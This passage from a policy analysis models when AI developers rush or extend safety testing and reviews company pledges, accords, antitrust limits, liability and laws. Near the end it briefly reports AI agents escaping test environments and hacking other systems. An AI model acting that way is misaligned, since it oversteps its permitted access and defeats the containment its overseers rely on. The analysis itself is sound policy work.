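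Internal use also creates risks. According to OpenAI, its researchers used GPT-5.6 so heavily during internal testing that average daily output per person was more than double the highest level for GPT-5.5. Delaying a public launch protects the public from misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't reduce the risks from internal use and may prolong them if staff keep using a model with known faults.

These incidents also make it harder to tell why a test did not happen. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026. A company might do that to launch sooner, but Anthropic had also recently paused some outside hacking tests because of what happened with Mythos 5. It has not said publicly which reason applied.

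## Which promises between developers can hold

Two developers that would both earn more if both tested fully could promise each other to do so. For such a promise to change a rival's best choice, the rival must be able to see whether the developer is keeping it, and the developer must lose more than it gains by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer's decision to wait must also depend on the other's, because a developer that waits whatever its rival does gives the rival no reason to wait.

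### When keeping a promise pays

In the prisoner's dilemma from "When firms launch before testing is finished", each developer earns 0.4025 if both test and 0.3025 if both rush. One that rushes while its rival tests earns 0.4405. If they compete only once, a promise to test won't hold, because a developer gains 0.038 by breaking it if its rival keeps it.

But AI developers launch one model after another, so they can respond to a broken promise at later launches. Suppose each promises to test for as long as the other does, and to rush every later model if it discovers a breach. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to profit from the next launch relative to profit from this one. Let *m* be the number of launches a developer can rush before its rival finds out.

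An honest developer earns 0.4025 every time. A cheat earns 0.4405 for *m* launches and 0.3025 from then on. With later launches weighted by *d*, that averages

(1 − *d*ᵐ) × 0.4405 + *d*ᵐ × 0.3025.

Cheating doesn't pay if this average is 0.4025 or less, which means that

*d*ᵐ ≥ (0.4405 − 0.4025) / (0.4405 − 0.3025) ≈ 0.275.

| Launches before discovery, *m* | Time taken, at one launch every two months | Lowest *d* at which the promise holds |
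|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 0.28 |
| 3 | 6 months | 0.65 |
| 6 | 1 year | 0.81 |
| 12 | 2 years | 0.90 |

Interest barely lowers *d*. At 12% a year, profit two months from now is worth 98% as much as profit today. But *d* also depends on the chance that the rivalry will continue in its present form. If the present rivalry has a one-in-four chance of ending before each launch, *d* falls to about 0.74, and the promise holds only if breaches are discovered within four launches.

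A race to automate research could lower *d* much further. A developer that expects the next model or two to settle the race has little to fear from later retaliation. If both developers know which launch will be the last, the promise fails completely. Both will rush at that launch because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since both will rush then anyway, neither can use the threat of rushing to deter the other from rushing at the launch before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first launch.

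Rushing forever after one breach is also a drastic response, and a mistaken accusation would trigger it. Such mistakes are likely, because a short test can have an innocent explanation, such as better automation. Retaliating for only one launch is more forgiving, but it works only if the breach is discovered quickly. When discovery takes one launch, the promise holds only if *d* is at least 0.38. When it takes three, the cheat has gained 0.114 and loses only 0.100 from the retaliation, so the promise fails however patient the developers are.

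Another drawback of retaliation is that developers retaliate by launching untested models, which also puts the public at risk. A fine would avoid this. If a developer that rushed were certain to be caught, a fine of just over 0.038 would remove the gain from rushing against an honest rival. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed 0.38, which is most of what a developer earns from a launch.

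All these figures assume that *k* is 0.9 and that a developer that cheats skips the whole test. At *k* = 0.8, where the problem is whether developers trust each other, the promise can hold without a threat. A developer gains less by cutting a week from a test than by skipping it, but a rival is also less likely to notice.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally contained an unconditional promise to pause the development and release of its models if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of ability. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. One executive, quoted by Semafor, explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

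Whether that reasoning is right depends on *k*. At *k* = 0.9, an unconditional promise gives a rival a reason to rush, but at *k* = 0.8 the same promise would be enough to make the rival test. For an ordinary launch, *k* is probably lower still, and a promise not to skip testing would do Anthropic little harm. The executive's argument is stronger for a race to automate research, where *k* could be close to one.

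Anthropic (2026) gave another reason, which is that a breach could be hard to detect. The old promise depended on whether a model had crossed a threshold of ability, and the company often couldn't tell. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution. But rivals can't tell whether a developer has broken its promise to pause if the developer itself doesn't know whether the condition for pausing has been met.

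Anthropic also credits the old policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. A promise needs that kind of response from rivals to hold. But all three companies faced similar public pressure, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's example led the other two to act.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, makes delay depend on competitors. It promises delay only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

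The company will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model similarly uses its lead to improve safety.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has the danger under control, it also promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. This is closer to the conditional promise in the calculation, but it requires evidence about all relevant competitors, so one careless developer frees Anthropic from it. If every developer made the same promise and waited for evidence from the others, they could all rush without breaking it.

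Neither commitment covers a close race between careful and careless developers, where the temptation to rush may be strongest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. The policy also sets no minimum testing window for any model.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decisions. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must also approve it. Anthropic must then also compare its safeguards with those of its competitors in its risk report.

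Anthropic's staff could reveal a breach. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and anyone at the company can report a suspected breach anonymously. Anthropic also promises that its contracts won't stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

Scheduled checks are slower, with risk reports every three to six months and a review about once a year by an outside firm of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. At one launch every two months, a breach could go unnoticed for three launches until the next report, which would require *d* to be at least 0.65, or for six launches until the next review, which would require at least 0.81. The outside firm doesn't assess whether Anthropic judged the risks correctly. The policy sets no penalty for a breach, although Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it confirms a breach reported by staff.

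Anthropic can also change the promise. Its board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company need not publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so a competitor that relies on the policy isn't guaranteed advance notice. Anthropic revised the policy four times between the February rewrite and July 2026. Some of those revisions strengthened outside checks, for example by letting the trust demand an external review.

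Some flexibility is good for testing. In 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises that the company won't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But under an April 2025 update, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this exception drew criticism.

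Under OpenAI's conditions, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The announcement is probably the most useful condition, because other developers would learn of the change directly instead of inferring it from a later system card.

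The clause works a little like the retaliation in the calculation, since a developer that drops its safeguards can expect OpenAI to loosen its own. But it is a weak deterrent, because OpenAI doesn't commit to responding, and a developer that already plans to rush may not care much about competing with a less careful OpenAI. It could also spread a race, because a single careless developer can trigger the clause.

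The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet, because once one dangerous model is on the market, a second may add little risk and a third even less. Each developer could be right that its own change makes little difference, even though the changes together remove most of the protection. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, oversees the framework, so outsiders have no formal role in deciding whether the conditions hold. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

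### Public support for slowing down

Calls for a pause have barely changed what developers do. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked them all to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused, as Felstead notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

The staff petition of July 2026 had more influential supporters. The *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than Axios reported. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The petition asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't commit any company to slowing down.

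John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed because the petition helps create "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. This could help if developers are willing to wait but doubt that their rivals are. However, a developer that plans to rush also earns more if its rivals test, so it too has reason to support a general slowdown. A developer's support is therefore weak evidence that it plans to wait.

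In September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to employees'. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Amodei explained that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

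Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Evaluators inside the company could notice a shortened test before the launch, when the company had not yet gained anything from cheating. This would make a promise much easier to sustain, provided the evaluators were free to warn others in time.

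Rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, supported the direction but thought the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

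A company can post a message of support without giving anything up, so actions are better evidence of commitment. Altman said that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators, and that it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a stock-market listing is expensive, so it is more convincing than a social media post, although companies also delay listings for other reasons.

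Karpf (2026), a critic of self-regulation, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, by contrast, kept preparing for its own listing and was already winning the race it wanted to slow. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also questions the comparison that Anthropic's Amodei makes between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company can report a breach but can't fine anyone, and the company might withdraw the invitation, much as Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute.

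Anthropic has begun to keep the promise. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had started working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed that legislation should cover them too. He also argues that competition can reward caution. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer that breaks a promise may lose staff as well as its reputation. But this depends on applicants noticing the breach, and they are more likely to notice a missing safety policy than a test that ended a week early.

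Amodei accepts that American developers can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, who would otherwise overtake them. This limits a long pause more than a longer test. If a developer tests every model for four extra weeks but keeps training the next one in the meantime, each launch comes four weeks later than it would have, and the delay does not grow from one model to the next. A limit on the speed of progress, by contrast, would use up more of the lead every month.

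### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The six American companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give the responsible staff enough authority, accept outside audits and have an independent board committee review their progress.

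President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but noted that it left questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

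The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

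These promises to hire an auditor by the end of the year are easy to check. But the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish, and no deadline requires a company to delay a launch until they do. An auditor could still make a later promise about testing easier to verify.

An internal safety team that finds a problem may still be unable to stop a launch if the executives who set the schedule can overrule it. Duball, citing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives were pushing for faster testing.

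Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" make a breach very hard to prove, because a company can always say that testing was not appropriate.

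None of these documents sets a fine for breaking a promise. The last column of the table lists the most likely consequence of a breach under each document.

| Promise | What it binds a developer to do | Who checks | Likely cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Delay highly capable models if it is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful | Executives, the board and the trust; outside reviewers in some cases | Complaints from staff, bad publicity |
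| OpenAI's framework | Reduce serious risks before release, with an exception for careless rivals | An internal advisory group | Bad publicity |
| Staff petition | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's pledge | Give outside evaluators lasting access | The evaluators | Public criticism from evaluators, loss of recruits |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls and hire an auditor | The auditor and a board committee | Trouble with the White House |
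| Paris Call | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts | No named body | Bad publicity |

### Whether competitors may agree to wait

A stronger agreement might be illegal under Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn some kinds automatically, including many agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could automatically condemn a joint pause too, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

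Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies other developers, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds. A developer that has to pause alone may lose its lead, so it has a reason to test less or hide a failure. Under the scheme, developers would have less to fear from a failed test because their rivals would have to pause too.

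The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Companies that each pause by their own choice face little risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. A formal pact carries the most risk. As a compromise, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. He also points out that the features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties, also prove that an agreement exists.

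Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competing on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the transaction. But a company would have to risk years of lawsuits to find out, and if it lost, it could owe three times the damages.

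Others think antitrust law permits more cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers can do joint safety work through several existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption to address safety. That is true of OpenAI's own testing, but it leaves open whether the company could sign a binding agreement with Anthropic to delay releases.

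Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for rules that restrict competition. Another feared that weighing safety against competition would invite many other excuses. The Chamber, a business lobby, selected the experts, so their views may not be typical of the profession.

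*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The payoffs in the calculation give some grounds for suspicion, because two developers that both test earn about a third more than two that both rush. A cartel that delayed new models just to sell old ones for longer could also increase its profits, so a court can't tell from higher profits whether an agreement protects the public or only the companies.

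Delay also affects some developers more than others. Stopping everyone where they are would preserve the leader's position, but it would also keep the leader from pulling further ahead. A new company with no older model to sell could run out of money while it waited. A broad exemption could therefore protect the largest developers even if their concern about safety was sincere.

An agreement limited to testing would probably be easier to defend than a pause. Developers could agree, for instance, to give outside evaluators at least 20 business days with each major model. Each company would set its own prices and features, and choose its own launch date once the evaluators had finished. Such an agreement would still delay products, so the companies would have good reason to ask for guidance first. Felstead favours a narrow arrangement like this, with conditions that stop companies from using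 it as cover for collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain danger levels, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but he doesn't expect such a law soon.

Developers can make their promises easier to check without any agreement. Each could commit to a minimum testing window and state in every system card when outside testers received the near-final model and when they finished. Many system cards leave out these dates. If these dates were public on launch day, competitors could discover a shortened test after one launch instead of three, and the lowest *d* at which a promise holds would fall from 0.65 to 0.28.

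## Which public rules lengthen testing

A law can bind a developer that would never promise to wait, or that would break its promise. But it gives developers a reason to test longer only if it prohibits early launches, increases their losses from an unsafe launch, reduces the advantage of launching first, or makes waiting more useful.

### Ruling out early launches

The most direct rule bans a launch until the model has passed certain tests, or until outside evaluators have had access to it for a set time. Developers may welcome such a rule because it binds their rivals too. In the worked example from "When firms launch before testing is finished", two firms with a *k* of 0.9 both rush, and a law requiring both to test would raise each firm's earnings by about a third. If the required test missed too many faults, the firms would earn more by rushing and would oppose the rule, although it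 would still protect the public.

A minimum also has to be long enough. Qi mistakenly claims that both firms launch on the early date, and relies on that claim to conclude that any quality standard above the level firms would choose makes society better off, up to the point where it causes excessive delay. The table shows the corrected example with a minimum applied and *k* = 0.6. The last column gives the total external harm from both launches, calculated with Qi's illustrative function and scaled so that the total without a rule is 100.

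| Earliest legal launch (months) | Actual launches (months) | Quality at launch | Firms' payoffs | External harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2.0 and 6.5 | 46% and 86% | 0.248 each | 100 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 and 6.5 | 53% and 86% | 0.279 and 0.248 | 77 |
| 3.0 | Both 3.0 | 59% | 0.255 each | 105 |
| 4.0 | Both 4.0 | 70% | 0.286 each | 58 |
| 6.5 | Both 6.5 | 86% | 0.310 each | 13 |

A three-month minimum does slightly more harm than no rule. Without a rule, the second firm prefers to wait until 6.5 months. If neither firm may launch before 3.0 months, the second firm earns slightly more by launching on that date and sharing the market than by waiting, so it launches early with a worse model. This happens only for minimums between about 2.8 and 3.1 months, but it shows how a legal minimum can become a target. Longer minimums greatly reduce the harm, and both firms earn more.

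Regulators also have to define the standard a developer must meet. Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to write technical standards for its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may only cause delay. A minimum number of days for testing is easier to check, but a developer could comply while giving evaluators poor access. A useful rule would therefore specify both how long evaluators have and what access they get.

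### Making developers pay for harm

Liability lets the developer choose the launch date but makes an unsafe launch more expensive. Choi and colleagues work out how much a developer should pay, starting with a firm that has no rivals.

A safe model earns the firm a profit of 1. Let *C* be what consumers gain beyond the price they pay, relative to that profit. Let *D* be the total harm from an unsafe model and *L* the part that the firm pays. As before, λ is the chance that the model is unsafe. From one period on the market, the firm expects to gain

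(1 − λ) − λ*L*,

while society as a whole expects to gain

(1 − λ)(1 + *C*) − λ*D*.

Now suppose the law sets

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

Society's gain is then 1 + *C* times the firm's gain. The same is true over two periods, with or without a test, so the launch date that is best for the firm is also best for society. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, *C* is 1 and the firm should pay for half the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would be too cautious, because it would bear the whole cost of a bad launch but receive only half the benefit of a good one.

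The formula aligns the two firms' joint interest with society's, but each may still want to beat the other. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend combining liability with policies that reduce first-mover advantages or make rival models less alike. In the worked example, however, higher liability is enough to end the race. At *k* = 0.9, raising *L* from 3 to 4 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. A firm that rushed alone would earn 0.14 instead of 0.44.

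Liability has less effect when a firm can shorten its work gradually. In Qi's analysis, with *k* at 0.7, a tax equal to the external harm delays the first launch from 0.38 to 0.78 units of time, but the best date for society is 2.64. The tax makes a poor model less profitable for both firms, and the first to launch still gets the larger share.

### When liability is too weak

A developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose *D* is 100 and *C* is 1, so the formula sets *L* at 50. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying 3, its real *L* is 3, and at *k* = 0.9 both firms rush again. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, using a model that caps a developer's payments at its sales revenue.

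Compulsory insurance could help, because a developer would pay the premium before launching. But Guerreiro and colleagues point out that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

Optimism also weakens the effect of liability. Suppose a regulator puts the chance of a fault at 30%, but the developers put it at 20%. In the worked example at *k* = 0.9, *L* would have to exceed about 6.9 to make them test whatever their rivals do. If they agreed with the regulator, 3.9 would be enough. A regulator could raise the penalty to offset this, but it would first have to know what the developers believed, and if pessimists faced lower penalties, every developer would have a reason to claim to be pessimistic.

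Harm can also be hard to trace to a particular model. A developer that expects courts to trace only one in ten of the harmful incidents its model causes will treat the penalty as a tenth of its stated amount.

### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a compulsory form of staged release, in which a regulator controls how many people can use a new model. The regulator first either allows a full release or limits the developer to a small group of users. It then uses what the group's experience has revealed to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

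A larger group is more likely to reveal a problem, but it also exposes more people to harm. Suppose 1,000 people might eventually use a model, and a trial with 100 of them would be certain to reveal its risks. Smaller trials work less reliably, and one with 25 people has a 50% chance. Let Λ be the expected later benefit of the information for each potential user, divided by the expected net cost of adding one person to the trial. With these numbers, the formula in the paper gives a best group size of

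100 × (5Λ)²,

up to a maximum of 100. If Λ is 0.1 for society, the trial should have 25 people. A developer that ignores most harm to outsiders, and is optimistic about the rest, might use a Λ of 0.2 and choose 100. The regulator can simply set the limit at 25, using its own estimate of the risk. It doesn't need to know what the developer believes, which is the main advantage over a tax.

The result depends on trusting the regulator, because Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's own beliefs. Their calculation can't show the harm done by a regulator that is much too fearful or that serves the largest companies. They also model only one developer. If there were several, requiring approval would probably slow a race as a minimum test would, as long as every serious rival needed approval.

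If a developer can't reverse a release, the model has no useful trial stage, and the regulator must either allow the release or forbid it. In practice, the developer of an open-weight model could first offer it to a small group on its own servers. The regulator could then decide whether to let the developer publish the weights.

### Whether a waiting period backfires

Some rules would make every developer wait a fixed time before launching. Qi argues that these rules do the opposite of what regulators intend. In Qi's model, a developer declares its AI system finished, freezes it and waits Δ months before launching. Qi claims that developers will respond by freezing their systems Δ months sooner, so they would launch on the same date as before but with worse systems.

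The proof doesn't support this claim. Let *r* be the rate at which delay reduces the value of a launch. In the example with months, a leader that freezes its model at date *a* earns

e^(−*r*Δ) × *kV*(*a*),

and the follower earns

e^(−*r*Δ) × (1 − *k*)*V*(6.5).

The waiting period multiplies both payoffs by the same factor. Qi divides both sides of the equation by that factor, which leaves the same condition that set the launch date without a rule. The freeze should therefore come on that original date, but Qi puts it Δ earlier, which doesn't follow from the equation.

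With *k* at 0.6 and a one-month waiting period, leading and following both yield about 0.236 for a model frozen at 2.0 months. A leader that froze its model at 1.0 month, as Qi predicts, would get only 0.141. The leader therefore still freezes its model at 2.0 months and launches it at 3.0. The model's quality is the same as before, so the extra month protects the public only if someone uses it to find and repair faults or to prepare for the launch.

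Qi also considers a rule that lets developers keep improving their models while they wait, and expects it to produce later and better launches. But under this rule a developer can declare its model finished a month early, keep working, and launch at 2.0 months as before. The rule has no effect unless the waiting period is longer than the developer would have taken anyway. To be useful, a waiting period should start when evaluators receive a near-final model and allow only repairs after that.

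Qi lists three conditions for the claim: a frozen model, intense competition and a first-mover advantage that begins with the declaration. These are not enough, even together. If every developer waits for the same time, the first to declare is also the first to launch, so it makes no difference whether declaring or launching first earns the larger share. An immediate reward for declaring, such as a higher share price, brings the freeze forward only slightly. If the leader received a bonus of 0.1 on the day it declared, a one-month waiting period would move that day forward by about one day.

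The claim is more plausible when a developer must meet a date that the rule doesn't move. If a large customer will choose its supplier on June 1, a one-month waiting period forces every bidder to freeze its model by May 1. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting developers show frozen models to such customers during the wait.

### Giving the delay a use

Delaying a release can do more good if some people use the model in the meantime. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that gives software defenders a new AI system before attackers can get it.

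Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from a published patch. Landolt and colleagues estimate the chance of completing each step in a week. For Claude Mythos Preview, they put it at 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an attack, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing one.

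At those rates, an attacker using Mythos Preview would need about seven weeks on average to find a flaw and build an attack. A defender with the same model would need about 10 weeks to ship a patch, and users would take another nine to install it everywhere. But an attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 would need almost 12 weeks, so giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview would let the average defender ship a patch before the attack is ready.

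When attackers and defenders always have the same model, progress from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks in the simulation from 0.27 to 0.34. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first brings it back to 0.27. The best head start is 24 weeks when there are two flaws to fix and about 12 weeks when there is one.

These figures are rough. Landolt and colleagues had five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimate the weekly rates from benchmark results and other evidence. They also chose the cost of delay from a range in which the best head start was neither zero nor as long as possible. Some early access was still best in 80% to 95% of their checks on the uncertain rates, so the results support a head start more strongly than they support any particular length.

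The model has only one lab, so it leaves out the risk that a rival ends defenders' head start by releasing an equally capable model to everyone. Anthropic gave defenders nine weeks with Mythos Preview before it released the more restricted Fable 5. Mozilla used its access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about 10 times as many as with Opus 4.6. A public rule could protect this head start by requiring rivals to give defenders early access too. Such a rule would suit hacking ability better than biological dangers, since defenders can't make people resistant to a disease in a few weeks.

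### Shrinking the prize

A *windfall clause* is a commitment by AI developers to give away much of any extremely large profit they make. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which a developer with a small lead cuts safety to stay ahead.

Without a clause, a team with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 builds an AI that is safe with probability 0.3. Now suppose the winner must donate 80% of its profit, and every team values a donated dollar at 60 cents, whoever donates it. Losing is no longer as bad as a disaster, so the leader takes full precautions. It keeps 0.20 of the prize, which is now safe, and values the donation at 0.48, so its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.68. The loser also values the donation at 0.48, so its payoff rises from zero to 0.48.

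In the version Bova and colleagues study, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. They find that developers have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. But developers also have to believe the winner will pay, and a company with extremely powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts.

A government could tax the winner without having to get signatures. But an ordinary profits tax might not work, because it takes the same percentage from the leader and the follower and so leaves *k* unchanged. For a tax to work, the losers have to value what the government does with the money. A windfall clause would also do little about a launch that is three weeks early, because such a launch is unlikely to bring an extreme profit. It is better suited to a race to automate research, where *k* could be close to one.

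Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models as another way to shrink the prize, since cheap alternatives make it harder for a leader to keep its customers. But Qi argues that a leader may launch sooner if it expects a free rival, and nobody can recall an unsafe open-weight model. Choi and colleagues also recommend giving universities wider access to computing power and data, which has fewer drawbacks and could weaken a race by making AI models less alike.

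### Longer reviews for the first product

Regulators can also reduce a lead by accident. Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the US approval process than later ones. Stern estimated the cost of such a delay at no less than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the delay also used up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, and smaller companies became less likely to go first.

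An earlier abstract, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, attributes the longer reviews mainly to uncertainty about procedure rather than to new technology. Approval times for later devices fell by about 40% when it was clearer what an application should contain.

A similar difference could remove the reason to hurry in AI. If the first model with a new dangerous ability needed four more weeks of review than the second, a three-week lead would disappear. But developers might wait for a rival to go through the first review, or describe a new ability as an old one. If regulators published clear instructions before the first application, they could spend the extra time on tests instead of on deciding how to test.

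### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Qi notes that the law also requires adversarial testing of the largest models.

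The Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before a launch, so a company can launch first and argue with the Commission later. The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of sales. For a developer that sees a one-in-ten chance of paying it, the expected cost is roughly one day of sales. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, so the Commission's power to cut off that access is probably the better deterrent.

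The Act's reach into testing itself is less clear. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

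In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026, provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days, which is at most slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that volunteers gives its rivals up to a month to get ahead. The order could do more good if the problem is a lack of trust between developers, especially if each could see that the others had accepted a review.

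California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety information. Qi contrasts it with SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have imposed safety requirements, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum testing period, but it gives developers' promises some legal force by letting the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. The maximum fine equals about 10 minutes of revenue for OpenAI, which has annualized revenue of about $50 billion. A developer can also avoid a breach by promising less in its framework.

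New York's RAISE Act also relies on developers to publish safety plans and promptly report serious incidents. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have delayed a launch directly, whereas a duty to publish puts pressure on developers mainly through embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit. Published plans may still help rivals check each other's promises, especially if the plans include testing dates.

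### Bills and a lawsuit

Three major proposals before the US Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which would remove the option of launching first and testing later. It comes closest to the scheme of Guerreiro and colleagues. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend on how readily the regulator used its power to block a model.

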